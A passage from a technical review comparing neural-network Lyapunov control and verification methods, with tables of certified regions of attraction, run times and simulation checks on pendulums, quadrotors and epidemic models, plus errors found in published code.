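Vibecheck's perfect score is stronger evidence because its developers did not help design the benchmark. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the tool in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Its success also depends on the problem. Vibecheck solved every ring for the six-state quadrotor, but in tests by Yarbrough and colleagues it failed on epidemic models with as few as four states.

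A related benchmark, cersyve, is easier. Its 12 problems concern safety certificates for control systems with two to six states. These certificates prove that trajectories never leave a safe set, but not that they converge. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12, and PyRAT and CORA solved 11 each.

Ladner and colleagues also measured each tool's start-up time. For α,β-CROWN it was 5.6 seconds, longer than any of the tool's complete runs on the two-state systems of Li and colleagues. In the tests of Yarbrough and colleagues, the tool found some counterexamples within 1.8 seconds of starting, while Yang and colleagues attributed most of an 11.3-second run to start-up. The studies evidently start timing at different points or use very different machines, so differences of a few seconds between papers are not meaningful.

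Another yearly competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for plants with neural-network controllers, but it mainly tests reachability. The tools compute a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach from a small box of starting states within a fixed time. They then check that this set avoids unsafe states or ends inside a goal region. The result doesn't prove stability, because it covers only a limited time. But it could enlarge a certified region, because if every state in the box reaches that region before the time runs out, the whole box belongs to the region of attraction.

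## Comparisons of whole methods, from training to certificate

Most published comparisons are between whole methods, each of which trains its own controller and Lyapunov function and then verifies them. A larger certified region may therefore be due to the controller, the Lyapunov function or the verifier. The methods also work in different domains, and the choice of domain can limit the certified region before training begins.

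### Taking the solver out of the training loop

In 2019, Chang, Roohi and Gao published neural Lyapunov control, a method that learned a neural Lyapunov function using counterexamples from an SMT solver. Dai and colleagues point out that the controllers were still linear, and Yang and colleagues say the method struggled on systems with more than two state variables.

In 2021, Dai and colleagues trained a neural-network controller and a neural-network Lyapunov function together. In each round, a mixed-integer solver searches for the state that most violates the Lyapunov conditions, and it usually finds several smaller violations along the way. One version adds all these states to the training data, while the other adjusts the weights to reduce the largest violation directly. Both versions need a full mixed-integer solve in every round.

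DITL (2023) added a search for counterexamples that takes less computation, using gradient ascent on the violation from random states. It also removed the requirement that the plant be a ReLU network, by putting linear upper and lower bounds on the plant's actual equations over each piece of the domain.

Yang and colleagues then removed the solver from training altogether. Each round of their method works as follows:

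1. Search the boundary of the box for the lowest value of V, and set the level ρ somewhat above it, so that the region can extend to the edge of the box.
2. Use gradient search to find states with V < ρ where V fails to decrease or the next state leaves the box.
3. Train the networks on all the violations found so far, while rewarding them for bringing a list of chosen states into the region.

The box starts small and grows to a preset size, and formal verification happens only after training. On the pendulum and path tracking, the resulting regions contain those of every earlier method in the comparison. The paper shows this only in plots, but Shi and colleagues later measured the areas. For the pendulum with large torque, the 2024 method's region has an area of 239, compared with 53 for DITL. For path tracking with the large limit, the areas are 18.3 and 14.4. Part of this gain comes from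 the less restrictive sublevel-set rule, which also enlarged the regions of DITL's own networks.

Training now took only 7 to 12 minutes per system, but verification was slow, taking 8.9 hours for the planar quadrotor with lidar.

### Certified training with branch and bound

Shi and colleagues attribute the long verification times to the training data. The counterexamples used for training are single states, while a verifier bounds the networks over boxes of states. Networks that behave identically at every state can have very different bounds. For example, −tanh x and 10 tanh x − 11 tanh x are the same function. If a verifier encloses each tanh between a chord and a tangent for x between 0 and 1, its upper bound is 0 for the first form and about 0.69 for the second. Training on sampled states doesn't favor the first form, because both give the same loss.

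Their method, CT-BaB, trains on the bounds themselves:

1. Cut the domain into tens of thousands of small boxes.
2. Compute a certified upper bound on the violation in each box, and adjust the weights to push the positive bounds below zero. This is possible because the bounds are differentiable functions of the weights.
3. After each pass through the data, halve every box that still has a positive bound, along the dimension that reduces the training loss most.
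4. Penalise the networks if too few random states satisfy V < 1. Without this penalty, they could meet the conditions by shrinking the region to almost nothing.
5. Give the final list of boxes to α,β-CROWN, which continues splitting where training stopped.

For the lidar quadrotor, the list grew from 44,032 boxes to 20 million during training. By then the bounds proved the condition in 94% of the boxes, and α,β-CROWN had to check another 2.7 billion pieces to finish the proof.

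The table compares this method with that of Yang and colleagues on the systems for which Shi and colleagues give total times. The pendulum and path-tracking rows use the larger input limits, except for the angle-only pendulum.

| System | Region, 2024 method | Region, CT-BaB | Verification, 2024 method | Verification, CT-BaB | Total, 2024 method | Total, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 239 | 505 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 8.9 min | 1.7 min |
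| Pendulum, angle only | 6.3 | 12.2 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 8.8 min | 11.9 min |
| Path tracking | 18.3 | 20.8 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 13.1 min | 3.4 min |
| Planar quadrotor | 3.3 | 54.4 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 1.24 h | 1.51 h |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 9.0 h | 2.8 h |

CT-BaB certifies a larger region on every system, though the gain on path tracking is only 14%. The reported 80-fold speedup on the planar quadrotor covers only verification. Training took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes, so the total time went up. Much of the speedup comes from reusing the boxes made during training. Without them, α,β-CROWN starts from the undivided domain and takes 144 seconds on the quadrotor, and it doesn't finish within 12 hours on the lidar version.

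The gain is clearest on the lidar quadrotor, where the newer method achieves a larger region in less than a third of the total time. Even there, the time ratio is approximate, because the older method's verification times match those in its original paper and so may come from a different machine.

CT-BaB also certified a region of size 1.35 for the cart-pole, compared with 0.037 for DITL. For the PVTOL aircraft it certified a region of size 47, but no earlier result was available for comparison. Shi and colleagues use a quadratic V for these two systems and the quadrotors, so the certified regions are ellipsoids, cut off where they reach the edge of the box. Only the two-state systems and the angle-only pendulum have a neural Lyapunov function.

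### The two-stage method

Li and colleagues changed how the method chooses its training states and its domain. They work in continuous time and build the controller so that it always respects the input limits and outputs the right input at the target. The sigmoid at the end of the Lyapunov network keeps V between 0 and 1.

The first stage aims for networks that almost work. Gradient search moves half the states in each batch into the current estimate of the region, where V is below a level close to 1, and moves the other half to where V is as close to 1 as possible, which should be outside the region. If all the states were outside, the region could collapse towards the target, and if all were inside, nothing would push it to grow. Meanwhile, the domain expands to include the trajectories that converge.

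The networks are trained on these states with several loss terms. One penalises deviations from Zubov's equation. Another compares V with the explicit solution, the tanh of a constant times the accumulated squared distance from the target. Simulating every trajectory until it converges would be slow, so the method simulates a short stretch and uses the network's own value of V at the end.

The earlier example dx/dt = −x + x³, with W = x²/(2 − x²), shows why this works. A trajectory takes 0.84 time units to get from 0.8 to 0.5 and accumulates 0.367 on the way. At 0.5, W = 0.143, which corresponds to a remaining distance of 0.144. The tanh of the sum of 0.367 and 0.144 is 0.471, which equals W at 0.8. Li and colleagues found that simulating as little as 0.01 seconds helped.

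A separate loss term trains the controller to make V fall faster along trajectories while the function V is held fixed. The networks also learn to keep V near 1 on the boundary of a box twice as large as the domain, which discourages controllers that let trajectories escape early in training.

The second stage is ordinary counterexample-guided training. It keeps the worst violations found by gradient search and trains on them, with a penalty on large changes to V near the target or the edge of the domain. It stops when the search has found no violations for a set number of rounds.

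### Regions and success rates over five runs

Li and colleagues ran their method and three earlier ones five times on each system, with different random starting weights each time. The table gives the average volume of the region and, in brackets, the number of successful runs.

| System | DITL | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | – | 1.4 (4) | 20.2 (4) | 57.6 (5) |
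| Double integrator | – | 18.2 (3) | 130 (3) | 303 (5) |
| Pendulum, large torque | 61 (5) | 70.6 (5) | 488 (4) | 2,947 (5) |
| Pendulum, small torque | – | 217 (3) | 306 (2) | 1,169 (5) |
| Path tracking, large limit | 9 (5) | 24.1 (5) | 15.3 (3) | 122 (5) |
| Path tracking, small limit | – | 14.9 (5) | 12.5 (5) | 73.8 (5) |
| Cart-pole | 0.021 (5) | – | 0.93 (1) | 306 (5) |
| PVTOL aircraft | – | – | 49.9 (4) | 19,100 (5, search only) |
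| Planar quadrotor | – | 2.3 (5) | 44.5 (4) | 6.6 million (5, search only) |
| Ducted fan | – | – | – | 43,100 (5, search only) |
| 3D quadrotor | – | – | – | 1.2 billion (5, simulation only) |

The two-stage method has the largest average region on every system and never fails by its own criterion. Five runs per system are too few to distinguish a 100% success rate from an 80% one on a single system, but across the nine systems on which both methods ran, the two-stage method succeeded in all 45 runs and CT-BaB in 30 of 45.

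Rerunning the older methods can change their ranking. Shi and colleagues report larger regions for CT-BaB than for the 2024 method under both path-tracking limits, but in these five-run averages the 2024 method has the larger regions under both. For the pendulum with large torque, the 2024 method's region averages 70.6 here, compared with 239 for the networks that Shi and colleagues measured. The two-stage method's region on this system is therefore 42 times as large as the 2024 method's using the first figure, or 12 times using the second.

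The 2024 method's average region is also smaller with large torque than with small torque. A motor with a higher torque limit can do everything a weaker one can, so the training must have found a worse controller or Lyapunov function for the easier, large-torque problem.

The two-stage method produces larger regions but takes more computation. Training took 15 to 23 minutes on most two-state systems, about 2 hours on the cart-pole and about 5 hours on the six-state systems. The cart-pole proof took another 21 hours, for a total of 23 hours, compared with 49 minutes for CT-BaB.

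The training times for the two pendulums are unknown. Li and colleagues list first-stage times of 1,169.27 and 2,946.59 seconds, but these figures agree with the certified areas in the table of regions, 1,169.2 and 2,946.5, and are almost certainly areas copied into the wrong table.

### What the ablation tests

Li and colleagues ran an ablation on the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor, removing parts of the method to see which ones mattered. When random sampling replaced the Zubov-guided sampling, every run failed all three checks, including simulation. Starting directly with counterexamples gave the same result, because violations accumulated faster than training could remove them. With the first stage alone, the quadrotor runs passed only the simulation check, like the cart-pole runs described earlier.

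The sampling and both stages are therefore necessary, at least on these two systems. But every variant kept the growing domain, so the ablation doesn't show how much of the larger region comes from the domain and how much from the training. The comparison with earlier methods can't separate the two effects either, since those methods kept their fixed boxes.

### Testing the headline ratios

The abstract says the regions are 5 to 150,000 times as large as the baselines', but the gain over the best earlier method is only 2.3-fold on the double integrator, 2.9-fold on the Van der Pol oscillator and 3.8-fold on the pendulum with small torque.

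The table shows how much the fixed boxes limited the earlier methods. It uses the boxes listed by Shi and colleagues, who give none for the Van der Pol oscillator or the double integrator.

| System | Two-stage region ÷ best earlier region | Two-stage region ÷ entire earlier box | Share of the box that the best earlier method certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 6.0 | 5.1 | 85% |
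| Pendulum, small torque | 3.8 | 2.0 | 53% |
| Path tracking, large limit | 5.1 | 3.4 | 67% |
| Path tracking, small limit | 5.0 | 2.1 | 41% |
| Cart-pole | 330 | 19 | 5.8% |
| PVTOL aircraft | 380 | 3.5 | 0.9% |
| Planar quadrotor | 150,000 | 1,200 | 0.8% |

On the pendulum with large torque, the size of the box accounts for nearly all of the difference. CT-BaB had certified 85% of its box, so no proof method could have certified much more without a larger one. On the PVTOL aircraft, most of the difference arises because the earlier method certified less than 1% of its box. Certifying all of it would have brought the method within a factor of 3.5 of the later result. On the planar quadrotor, the size of the box and the fraction certified both have large effects. The earlier figure of 2,400 is for the narrower box of Yang and colleagues.

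A low share can have causes other than a weak proof. In six dimensions, the corners make up most of a box, and they combine the largest tilt with the highest speeds. Many of those states may be impossible to recover from with limited thrust, whatever the controller. The quadratic V also limits the share, because an ellipsoid inside a six-dimensional box leaves most of the box uncovered. A neural V, as in the two-stage method, isn't restricted to ellipsoids.

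The six-state ratios also compare results from a gradient search with formal proofs. The cart-pole is the largest system for which the two-stage method has a formal proof of convergence to a small set around the target, so the best-supported large ratio is 330. That ratio uses the only one of five CT-BaB runs that succeeded. With the region of 1.35 that Shi and colleagues report for their own network, the ratio would be 227.

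The support is weaker still for the 3D quadrotor. More than a million simulated trajectories from the region all converged, but Li and colleagues say that longer gradient searches often still found violations. Where a search found a violation, the learned V is not a valid Lyapunov function over the region, even if the controller works.

The methods also still differ in their time models. Li and colleagues say they chose discrete-time baselines because two existing continuous-time methods didn't keep the target an equilibrium, which made those methods' guarantees unsound.

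### Structured Lyapunov networks

In a November 2026 study, Ledesma Martin and Pauli train controllers of the same size, in the same boxes, with the same mixed-integer solver, and change only the type of Lyapunov function V. The controllers still adapt to V during training, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it is better controlled than comparisons between papers.

Some of the types satisfy V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 by construction, which leaves only the decrease condition to prove. They compare six:

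- A plain ReLU network g, with V = g(x) − g(0). Here the solver must also prove that V is positive.
- The same network with negative values cut off and a small multiple of |x₁| + |x₂| added, which makes V positive.
- Two input-convex networks, whose weights guarantee a convex function of the state. One adds a small multiple of |x₁| + |x₂| and the other a small multiple of |x|². Their sublevel sets are always convex.
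- A Polyak–Łojasiewicz network, or PLNet, with V = ½|G(x) − G(0)|². The network G can't stretch any distance by more than a factor ν or shrink it to less than a factor μ.
- A fixed quadratic function, with training only for the controller.

The limits on G keep the sublevel sets of a PLNet close to round, because V lies between ½μ²|x|² and ½ν²|x|². If the solver has proved the decrease condition in a square box of half-width d, the certified region includes every state within μd/ν of the target, because V is at least ½μ²d² outside the box. With ν/μ = 4 and d = 12, the values in the main pendulum experiment, the certified region has an area of at least 28. Reducing the ratio to 2 with the same d would raise this lower bound to 113.

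Ledesma Martin and Pauli also add an expansion step that needs no retraining. After proving the decrease condition in the training box, the solver checks the condition in a thin ring around it. If the proof succeeds, the ring joins the box and the solver checks the next ring. It stops at the first failure or at a preset limit. The method then computes a new sublevel set for the enlarged box. The table gives average areas over five runs.

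| Lyapunov function | Pendulum, training box | Pendulum, expanded | Path tracking, training box | Path tracking, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Plain network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Network with added absolute values | 25 | 112 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Convex network with added absolute values | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Convex network with added square | 34 | 212 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
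| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |

The PLNet is clearly best on the pendulum. On path tracking it has a small lead in the training box, but the ranking reverses after expansion, when the fixed quadratic certifies a region more than twice as large. On the pendulum, the fixed quadratic also beats every neural type except the PLNet, so replacing it with a network doesn't guarantee a larger region.

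All types succeeded in every run, except for one failure by the convex network with the added square on the pendulum. The PLNet and the quadratic passed verification on the pendulum at the first attempt, while the plain network needed more than five rounds on average. Total times on the pendulum ranged from under 3 minutes for the quadratic to 6 minutes for the convex network with the added square, on an eight-core desktop computer.

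Expansion increases the average area on the pendulum by a factor of four to six and takes about two minutes. This provides some of the evidence missing from the two-stage ablation. The plain networks, trained with a procedure modelled on DITL's, have a certified area nearly five times as large once the solver searches beyond the training box. The box therefore probably explains much of why DITL's pendulum region is small. Whether CT-BaB networks could also be certified outside their box is untested, and on path tracking the plain networks' area grew by only about 60%.

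Even the expanded pendulum regions may be smaller than what could be certified, because most runs seem to have ended at the preset half-width limit of 30 rather than at a failed proof. For the PLNet, the average half-width of 28.2 and standard deviation of 4.0 are consistent with four runs that reached the limit and one that stopped at 21. The figures for the quadratic are consistent with four runs at 30 and one at 16.

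In a separate test with one run per setting, lowering the PLNet's ratio ν/μ from 4 to 2 raised the expanded pendulum area from 558 to 1,511. That is about half the two-stage method's average of 2,947, although its final box extends four times as far in speed. The lower ratio took three rounds of training and verification instead of one. Ledesma Martin and Pauli warn that overly strict limits may prevent the network from representing any valid Lyapunov function.

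### End-to-end times with the controller already trained

Yarbrough and colleagues compare complete searches for a Lyapunov function, from random weights to certificate. Their tool Hyperlyve can't train controllers, so every method received the same closed loop. This removed one source of differences, but it also kept the two-stage method from adapting the controller to the proof. Each run had a limit of one hour.

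| System | States | Fossil | LyZNet | Li and colleagues: training + verification | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system, small box | 2 | 11.6 s | 225 s | 258 + 152 s | 8.3 s |
| Polynomial system, large box | 2 | over 1 hour | 175 s | over 1 hour | 19 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 703 s | 318 s | 395 + 200 s | 11 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | over 1 hour | 251 s | 269 + 156 s | 43 s |
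| Two-link arm | 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | no usable certificate | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic | 3 | 2.6 s | 150 s | – | 7.0 s |
| Epidemic | 4 | 3.1 s | over 1 hour | – | 6.3 s |
| Epidemic | 5 | 112 s | – | – | 10.3 s |
| Epidemic | 6 | 111 s | – | – | 8.3 s |
| Epidemic | 7 | 642 s | – | – | 13 s |
| Epidemic | 8 to 10 | over 1 hour | – | – | 17 to 77 s |

Hyperlyve is fastest on every system except the two smallest epidemic models, where Fossil takes about half as long. The times for Fossil and Hyperlyve cover the whole loop of training, checking and retraining. They are averaged over only the runs that produced a certificate, which makes a method that sometimes fails look better than it is. Fossil failed in one of five runs on each of the six-state and seven-state epidemic models.

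The networks differ widely in size. Fossil's Lyapunov functions have 5 to 10 neurons with a squaring activation, which makes V a polynomial. LyZNet's have 20 to 60 neurons, the two-stage method's have 80 to 128, and Hyperlyve's have 16 to 48 ReLU neurons. Yarbrough and colleagues took the competitors' sizes from the most similar systems in the original papers. This is reasonable, but a smaller network might have been enough for the two-stage method on the two-state systems, and would have been quicker to train and verify.

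The two-stage method's verification times are also puzzling. Li and colleagues report less than 4 seconds for each of their own two-state systems, but here verification took 152 seconds on the polynomial system and 200 seconds on the pendulum. The systems and hardware differ, but Yarbrough and colleagues don't explain the roughly 50-fold gap. Even without verification, the two-stage method would be slower than Hyperlyve, because training alone takes more than four minutes.

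The methods also certify different things. LyZNet and the two-stage method certify an invariant region, whereas Fossil and Hyperlyve only check the conditions throughout a given box. Yarbrough and colleagues report no volumes. A fair comparison would need the largest invariant set that each certificate supports.

The epidemic models are an exception because their domain is invariant, meaning that trajectories never leave it. An infected share of 0 can't fall further, and at a share of 1 there is nobody left to infect, so recovery brings it down. A successful check then covers the whole domain except for a tiny region excluded around the target. The results for these models, which have up to ten states, are therefore the strongest for Hyperlyve in the table, although the models have no neural controller.

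Hyperlyve took 3,194 seconds on the two-link arm, which has the largest controller of the systems tested, and finished less than seven minutes before the time limit. Checking the final Lyapunov function took only 143 of those seconds. The rest went into training and into checking candidates that failed, so a faster verifier would help mainly by shortening those earlier checks. The two-stage method produced no certificate for the arm in some runs, and in two others it certified only a vanishingly small region.

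## Certified regions compared with simulated trajectories

Judging how conservative a proof is requires comparing the certified region with the true region, whose size can be estimated by simulation. Researchers pick random starting states in a box, simulate the closed loop from each, and count how many converge. If 40% converge, the true region fills about 40% of the box, and a certificate that covers 10% of the box captures about a quarter of the true region. The simulated share rises when the controller improves, and a tighter proof brings the certified share closer to it.

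### Errors in the simulated region

For systems with few state variables, random sampling is the smallest source of error. If 40% of 100,000 simulated trajectories converge, the standard error is only 0.15 percentage points. The test used to decide whether a trajectory has converged can introduce a much larger error.

The earlier system dx/dt = −x + x³ has the true region −1 < x < 1. Suppose each simulation lasts 10 time units and a start counts as convergent if |x| ends below 10⁻⁵. Only starts with |x| below 0.215 pass, so the estimate covers about a fifth of the true region. With a threshold of 0.01, it covers 99.999%. However, a loose threshold may also count trajectories that settle near the target without converging to it. It is safer to stop each simulation once the trajectory enters a region where convergence is already proven.

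Li and colleagues recommend small time steps and long simulations when estimating the region during training, because large steps can make convergent trajectories look as if they fail to converge.

### What a million successful simulations prove

Simulation can also test a region whose stability has not been proved. Suppose a share p of the states in the region fails to converge. The chance that n independent starting states all miss that share is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. If all n simulations converge, one can therefore be 95% confident that p is at most about 3/n.

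Li and colleagues simulated a million trajectories on the twelve-state 3D quadrotor, and all of them converged. If the starting states were independent, the share that fail is at most about three in a million, at 95% confidence. If the starting states were also spread evenly over the region, the same bound applies to the share of its volume that fails. The region's average volume is 1.2 billion, so the failing volume would be at most about 3,500.

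In twelve dimensions, a failing region that fills only three millionths of the volume can still be wide. The table gives the width of the largest failing region that could go unnoticed at this confidence level, as a percentage of the whole region's width, assuming both have the same shape.

| States | Width that a million starts could miss | Starts needed to limit the width to 10% |
|---|---|---|
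| 2 | 0.17% | 300 |
| 4 | 4.2% | 30,000 |
| 6 | 12% | 3 million |
| 12 | 35% | 3 trillion |

A certificate covers every state in its region, including those the simulations don't sample. It also checks whether V decreases, and a trajectory can converge even if V fails to decrease somewhere along it. The violations that Li and colleagues found with longer gradient searches therefore show that this V is not a valid certificate, but they don't contradict the simulations.

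Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, propose a check that lies between sampling and proof. It estimates the worst rate of change of V instead of the share of failing states:

1. Start many searches at random in the region. Each climbs towards states where V decreases least, with some random noise.
2. Divide the results into groups and keep the worst value from each.
3. Fit a probability distribution for extreme values that has a finite upper limit.
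4. Compute an upper confidence bound on that limit, and accept the region if the bound is negative and the distribution fits the data.

The confidence that Zanotta and colleagues state, 99% in their two-state test, holds only if the searches have explored the region well enough. They acknowledge that a finite run can't establish this in general, so they call the result a conditional certificate.

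### Shares certified without a controller

The clearest certified-to-true ratios come from the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time:

dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ − μ(1 − x₁²)x₂.

Reversing time makes the origin stable and turns the oscillator's limit cycle into the boundary of the region of attraction. Trajectories of the original oscillator settle on this cycle, so simulating them traces the boundary. For μ = 1, the true region has an area of about 13.7.

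In *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) compare a neural Lyapunov function with two quadratic ones on this system. They check the neural function with dReal and prove separately that it decreases along trajectories near the origin. The neural function's region is the largest of the three and nearly fills the true region of attraction in their plot, but they report no areas.

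The missing figure for their standard quadratic can be calculated. Solving the Lyapunov equation for the linear part gives V = 1.5x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂², whose rate of change is

−x₁² − x₂² + x₁²x₂(2x₂ − x₁).

This is negative everywhere in the set V < 2.30 except at the origin. The set is an ellipse with an area of 6.5, or 47% of the true region's area. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos also optimised the quadratic, but its region barely changed, so certifying most of the rest probably requires a region of a different shape.

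*LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives percentages for sixth-degree sum-of-squares functions and for neural functions trained on Zubov's equation. The table combines these percentages with the quadratic result and those of Zanotta and colleagues. None of these systems has a controller.

| System | Lyapunov function | Check | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | quadratic | calculation above | 47% |
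| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | sum-of-squares | sum-of-squares | 94.1% |
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | neural | dReal | 94.8% |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | sum-of-squares | sum-of-squares | 70.9% |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | neural | dReal | 85.2% |
| Two-machine power system | sum-of-squares | sum-of-squares | 18.5% |
| Two-machine power system | neural | dReal | 82.3% |
| Van der Pol (SCORE) | sum-of-squares | sum-of-squares | 95% |
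| Van der Pol (SCORE) | same polynomial | statistical | 83% |
| Van der Pol (SCORE) | simpler function | statistical | 37% |

At μ = 1, replacing the quadratic with a sixth-degree polynomial doubles the certified area, but replacing the polynomial with a network adds less than one percentage point. Training and verifying that network took 24 minutes on a laptop. The network has a clearer advantage at μ = 3, where the boundary has sharper bends.

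On the power system, the network certifies more than four times the area that the polynomial does. The power system's equations contain a sine, which the sum-of-squares method replaced with a Taylor expansion. Raising the polynomial's degree didn't seem to help. Serry, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* that learned certificates have generally not done much better than fixed templates such as quadratics and polynomials. That agrees with the first Van der Pol result but not with the power system result.

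The LyZNet paper doesn't define its percentages. For the Van der Pol oscillator, they must be shares of the true region, because at μ = 1 even a rectangle drawn around that region fills only about 60% of the box. For the power system, the true region has infinite area. Over time t, friction shrinks the area of any set of states by a factor of e^(−0.5t), yet the flow maps the region of attraction onto itself, so its area can't be finite. The 82.3% can therefore only be a share of a bounded window, and a wider window would lower it. The ratio between the two methods' percentages doesn't depend on the window as long as both certified regions lie inside it.

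In the SCORE results, changing the check while keeping the polynomial loses 12 percentage points, probably because the rate of change is close to zero near the edge and leaves no room for a confidence margin. Changing the function while keeping the check loses another 46 points.

The regions certified with neural functions also leave out area near the edge of the true region of attraction. Zubov's theorem puts that edge at level 1, but the highest levels that dReal could verify were 0.87 and 0.64 on the two Van der Pol systems and 0.74 on the power system. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, attribute such gaps to approximation error and to a compromise over network size, since a larger network can approximate the true solution more closely but is harder to verify.

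### The pendulum with a linear controller

Without a torque limit, the inverted pendulum may not be a test of conservatism, because LyZNet proves in about a millisecond that one common linear controller stabilises it from every state.

A torque limit makes the problem much harder. *Lyapunov-Based Certified Region-of-Attraction Estimation for Constrained LQR-Controlled Systems* (Demirhan Coskun, Coskun and colleagues) applies a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) to three pendulums, with torque limits of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of mgl. At the lowest limit, the motor can't hold the rod at rest if it leans more than 7° from upright. A rod that leans further can still recover if it is already moving towards upright at the right speed, so the true region of attraction is stretched along a diagonal of the state space. The paper's Lyapunov function adds an energy term that stays small along this diagonal.

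The true region in each of the nine cases was approximated from 100,000 simulations, with starts up to π radians from upright and speeds up to 10 radians per second. The plots show larger estimated regions for the new function than for a quadratic one, but the share of the true region that each covers isn't reported. The controller stabilised every simulated start inside the estimated regions. Each simulation lasts 10 seconds with steps of 0.1 seconds. On the shortest pendulum, the fastest part of the controlled motion decays with a time constant of about 0.05 seconds, which is half a simulation step, so the simulated boundary may be slightly wrong there.

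The regions are called certified, but the level of V also comes from sampling. The algorithm starts with a high level and lowers it whenever a random state violates the decrease condition. Each test run drew 1,000 states. Even if all 1,000 had fallen inside the final region and satisfied the condition, the sampling bound would still allow violations in 0.3% of the region. A dReal check outside a small neighbourhood of the target, with a local argument inside it, could turn these estimates into proofs.

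### Neural controllers

Published comparisons for neural controllers tend to omit the size of either the certified region or the true region. Wang and Fazlyab (2024), in *Actor-Critic Physics-Informed Neural Lyapunov Control*, verify regions two to four times as large as those of other methods on four two-state systems, but don't estimate the true regions. For the LQR, they count only states where the controller's demand stays within the input limit. The pendulum simulations above include starting states where the motor is at its limit, so part of the advantage over the LQR may come from this restriction.

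*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a fixed height. On this three-state system, V decreases on a set larger than any certified sublevel set. According to the paper, this suggests that the true region is larger than the certified one. That is plausible, but a trajectory can leave a set where V decreases, so simulations from the extra states would be better evidence.

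The best simulation data come from Dai and colleagues' planar quadrotor. They drew 10,000 initial states from a box with about twice the volume of the box where they verified the Lyapunov conditions, then simulated both their neural controller and an LQR from each state.

| | Neural controller succeeds | Neural controller fails |
|---|---|---|
| LQR succeeds | 8,078 | 0 |
| LQR fails | 1,918 | 4 |

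The neural controller recovers from 99.96% of the starts and the LQR from 80.8%. There is no start from which the LQR recovers and the neural controller doesn't, so with 95% confidence such starts make up at most 0.03% of the box. Dai and colleagues found that the LQR's failures involve thrusts beyond the rotors' limits, and that raising the limits lets it recover from many of those starts. The neural controller was trained with the limits in place.

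This comparison shows that the neural controller is better, but not that its certificate is tight. The certified region is a sublevel set inside the verified box, so it can contain at most half of the states from which the neural controller recovers. If it were an ellipsoid, it would contain at most about 4% of them. Dai and colleagues don't report its volume.

The simulations also use the original equations of motion rather than the fitted network that the proof covers. On the 3D quadrotor, the Lyapunov function V sometimes rises along the simulated trajectories, although all of them still reach the target. Li and colleagues' quadrotor controller also works in simulation where its Lyapunov function fails.

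### How the losses grow with dimension

The quadratic covers 47% of the Van der Pol region, which corresponds to 69% of the width along each axis. With the same loss per axis in twelve dimensions, it would cover about 1% of the volume. Even a 95% share in two dimensions would fall to 74% in twelve.

The shape of the certified region also matters more. In the LyZNet paper, Liu and colleagues test a ten-state system without a controller, using a box that extends 1 unit from the origin in each direction. A single quadratic function certifies the largest ball inside the box, which fills 0.25% of it. Five functions, each covering two states, together certify 30%, and ten functions, each covering one state, certify the entire box. All three tests use quadratic functions and the same solver, so the difference comes from how the proof divides the states. With a box ten times as wide, the single-function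 check didn't finish in 12 hours, while the ten-function version took less than half a minute and certified a cube half as wide as the box.

Computing time can limit the size of the certified region. On a three-state Lorenz system with a neural controller, Wang and Fazlyab verified one level of V and didn't search for the largest, because verification took too long. SCORE's statistical check handled 500 states within 10 minutes, while sum-of-squares programming handled no more than 20. That test system is linear and stable, though, so its true region is the whole state space, which an eigenvalue computation would establish in about a second. The result shows that the check can run on large systems, but not how much of a bounded region it would certify.

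A method can also enlarge the certified region without finding a better Lyapunov function. Any state that reaches the certified region in one step belongs to the region of attraction, so the method can add all such states and repeat. Serry and colleagues note that the growing region converges to the true region of attraction, but its description becomes more complicated at every step, which makes the approach impractical for formal verification.

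## Errors found when published results were rerun

Many of the certified regions compared so far come from published code, and other researchers have since found mistakes in some of it. In the worst cases, the proof doesn't cover the region, or even the target state, that the paper names.

### A minimum in place of a maximum

The discrete-time method DITL was supposed to verify its PVTOL aircraft for all states with 0.1 ≤ ‖x‖∞ ≤ 1. The infinity norm ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute value among a state's coordinates, so this domain is a box with a small cube around the target removed. Yang and colleagues found that the code applied the lower limit to the smallest absolute value instead. It therefore skipped every state with at least one coordinate within 0.1 of zero, when it should have skipped only those with all six coordinates that close.

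The intended cut-out fills a millionth of the box, but the mistaken one fills 47% of it (1 − 0.9⁶). The check therefore skips every state in which the aircraft is level or at rest, including (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), where it hovers half a metre to one side of the target. The other 53% consists of 64 separate blocks, one for each combination of signs. Any trajectory from one of these blocks to the target must cross unchecked states, so the check doesn't prove convergence even from the states it covered.

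The faulty code, which was available until at least 10 December 2023, reproduces the paper's results. The mistake had been corrected by 29 December, but Yang and colleagues found that the corrected version couldn't finish training on this aircraft. They therefore count the four-state cart-pole as the largest system DITL has handled. The later method of Shi and colleagues did certify a region for the aircraft, so the system itself isn't the obstacle, but there is no valid DITL region to compare with theirs. The 8.9-fold speedup of α,β-CROWN over DITL's verifier on this system applies only to the faulty domain.

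### Controllers that push at the target

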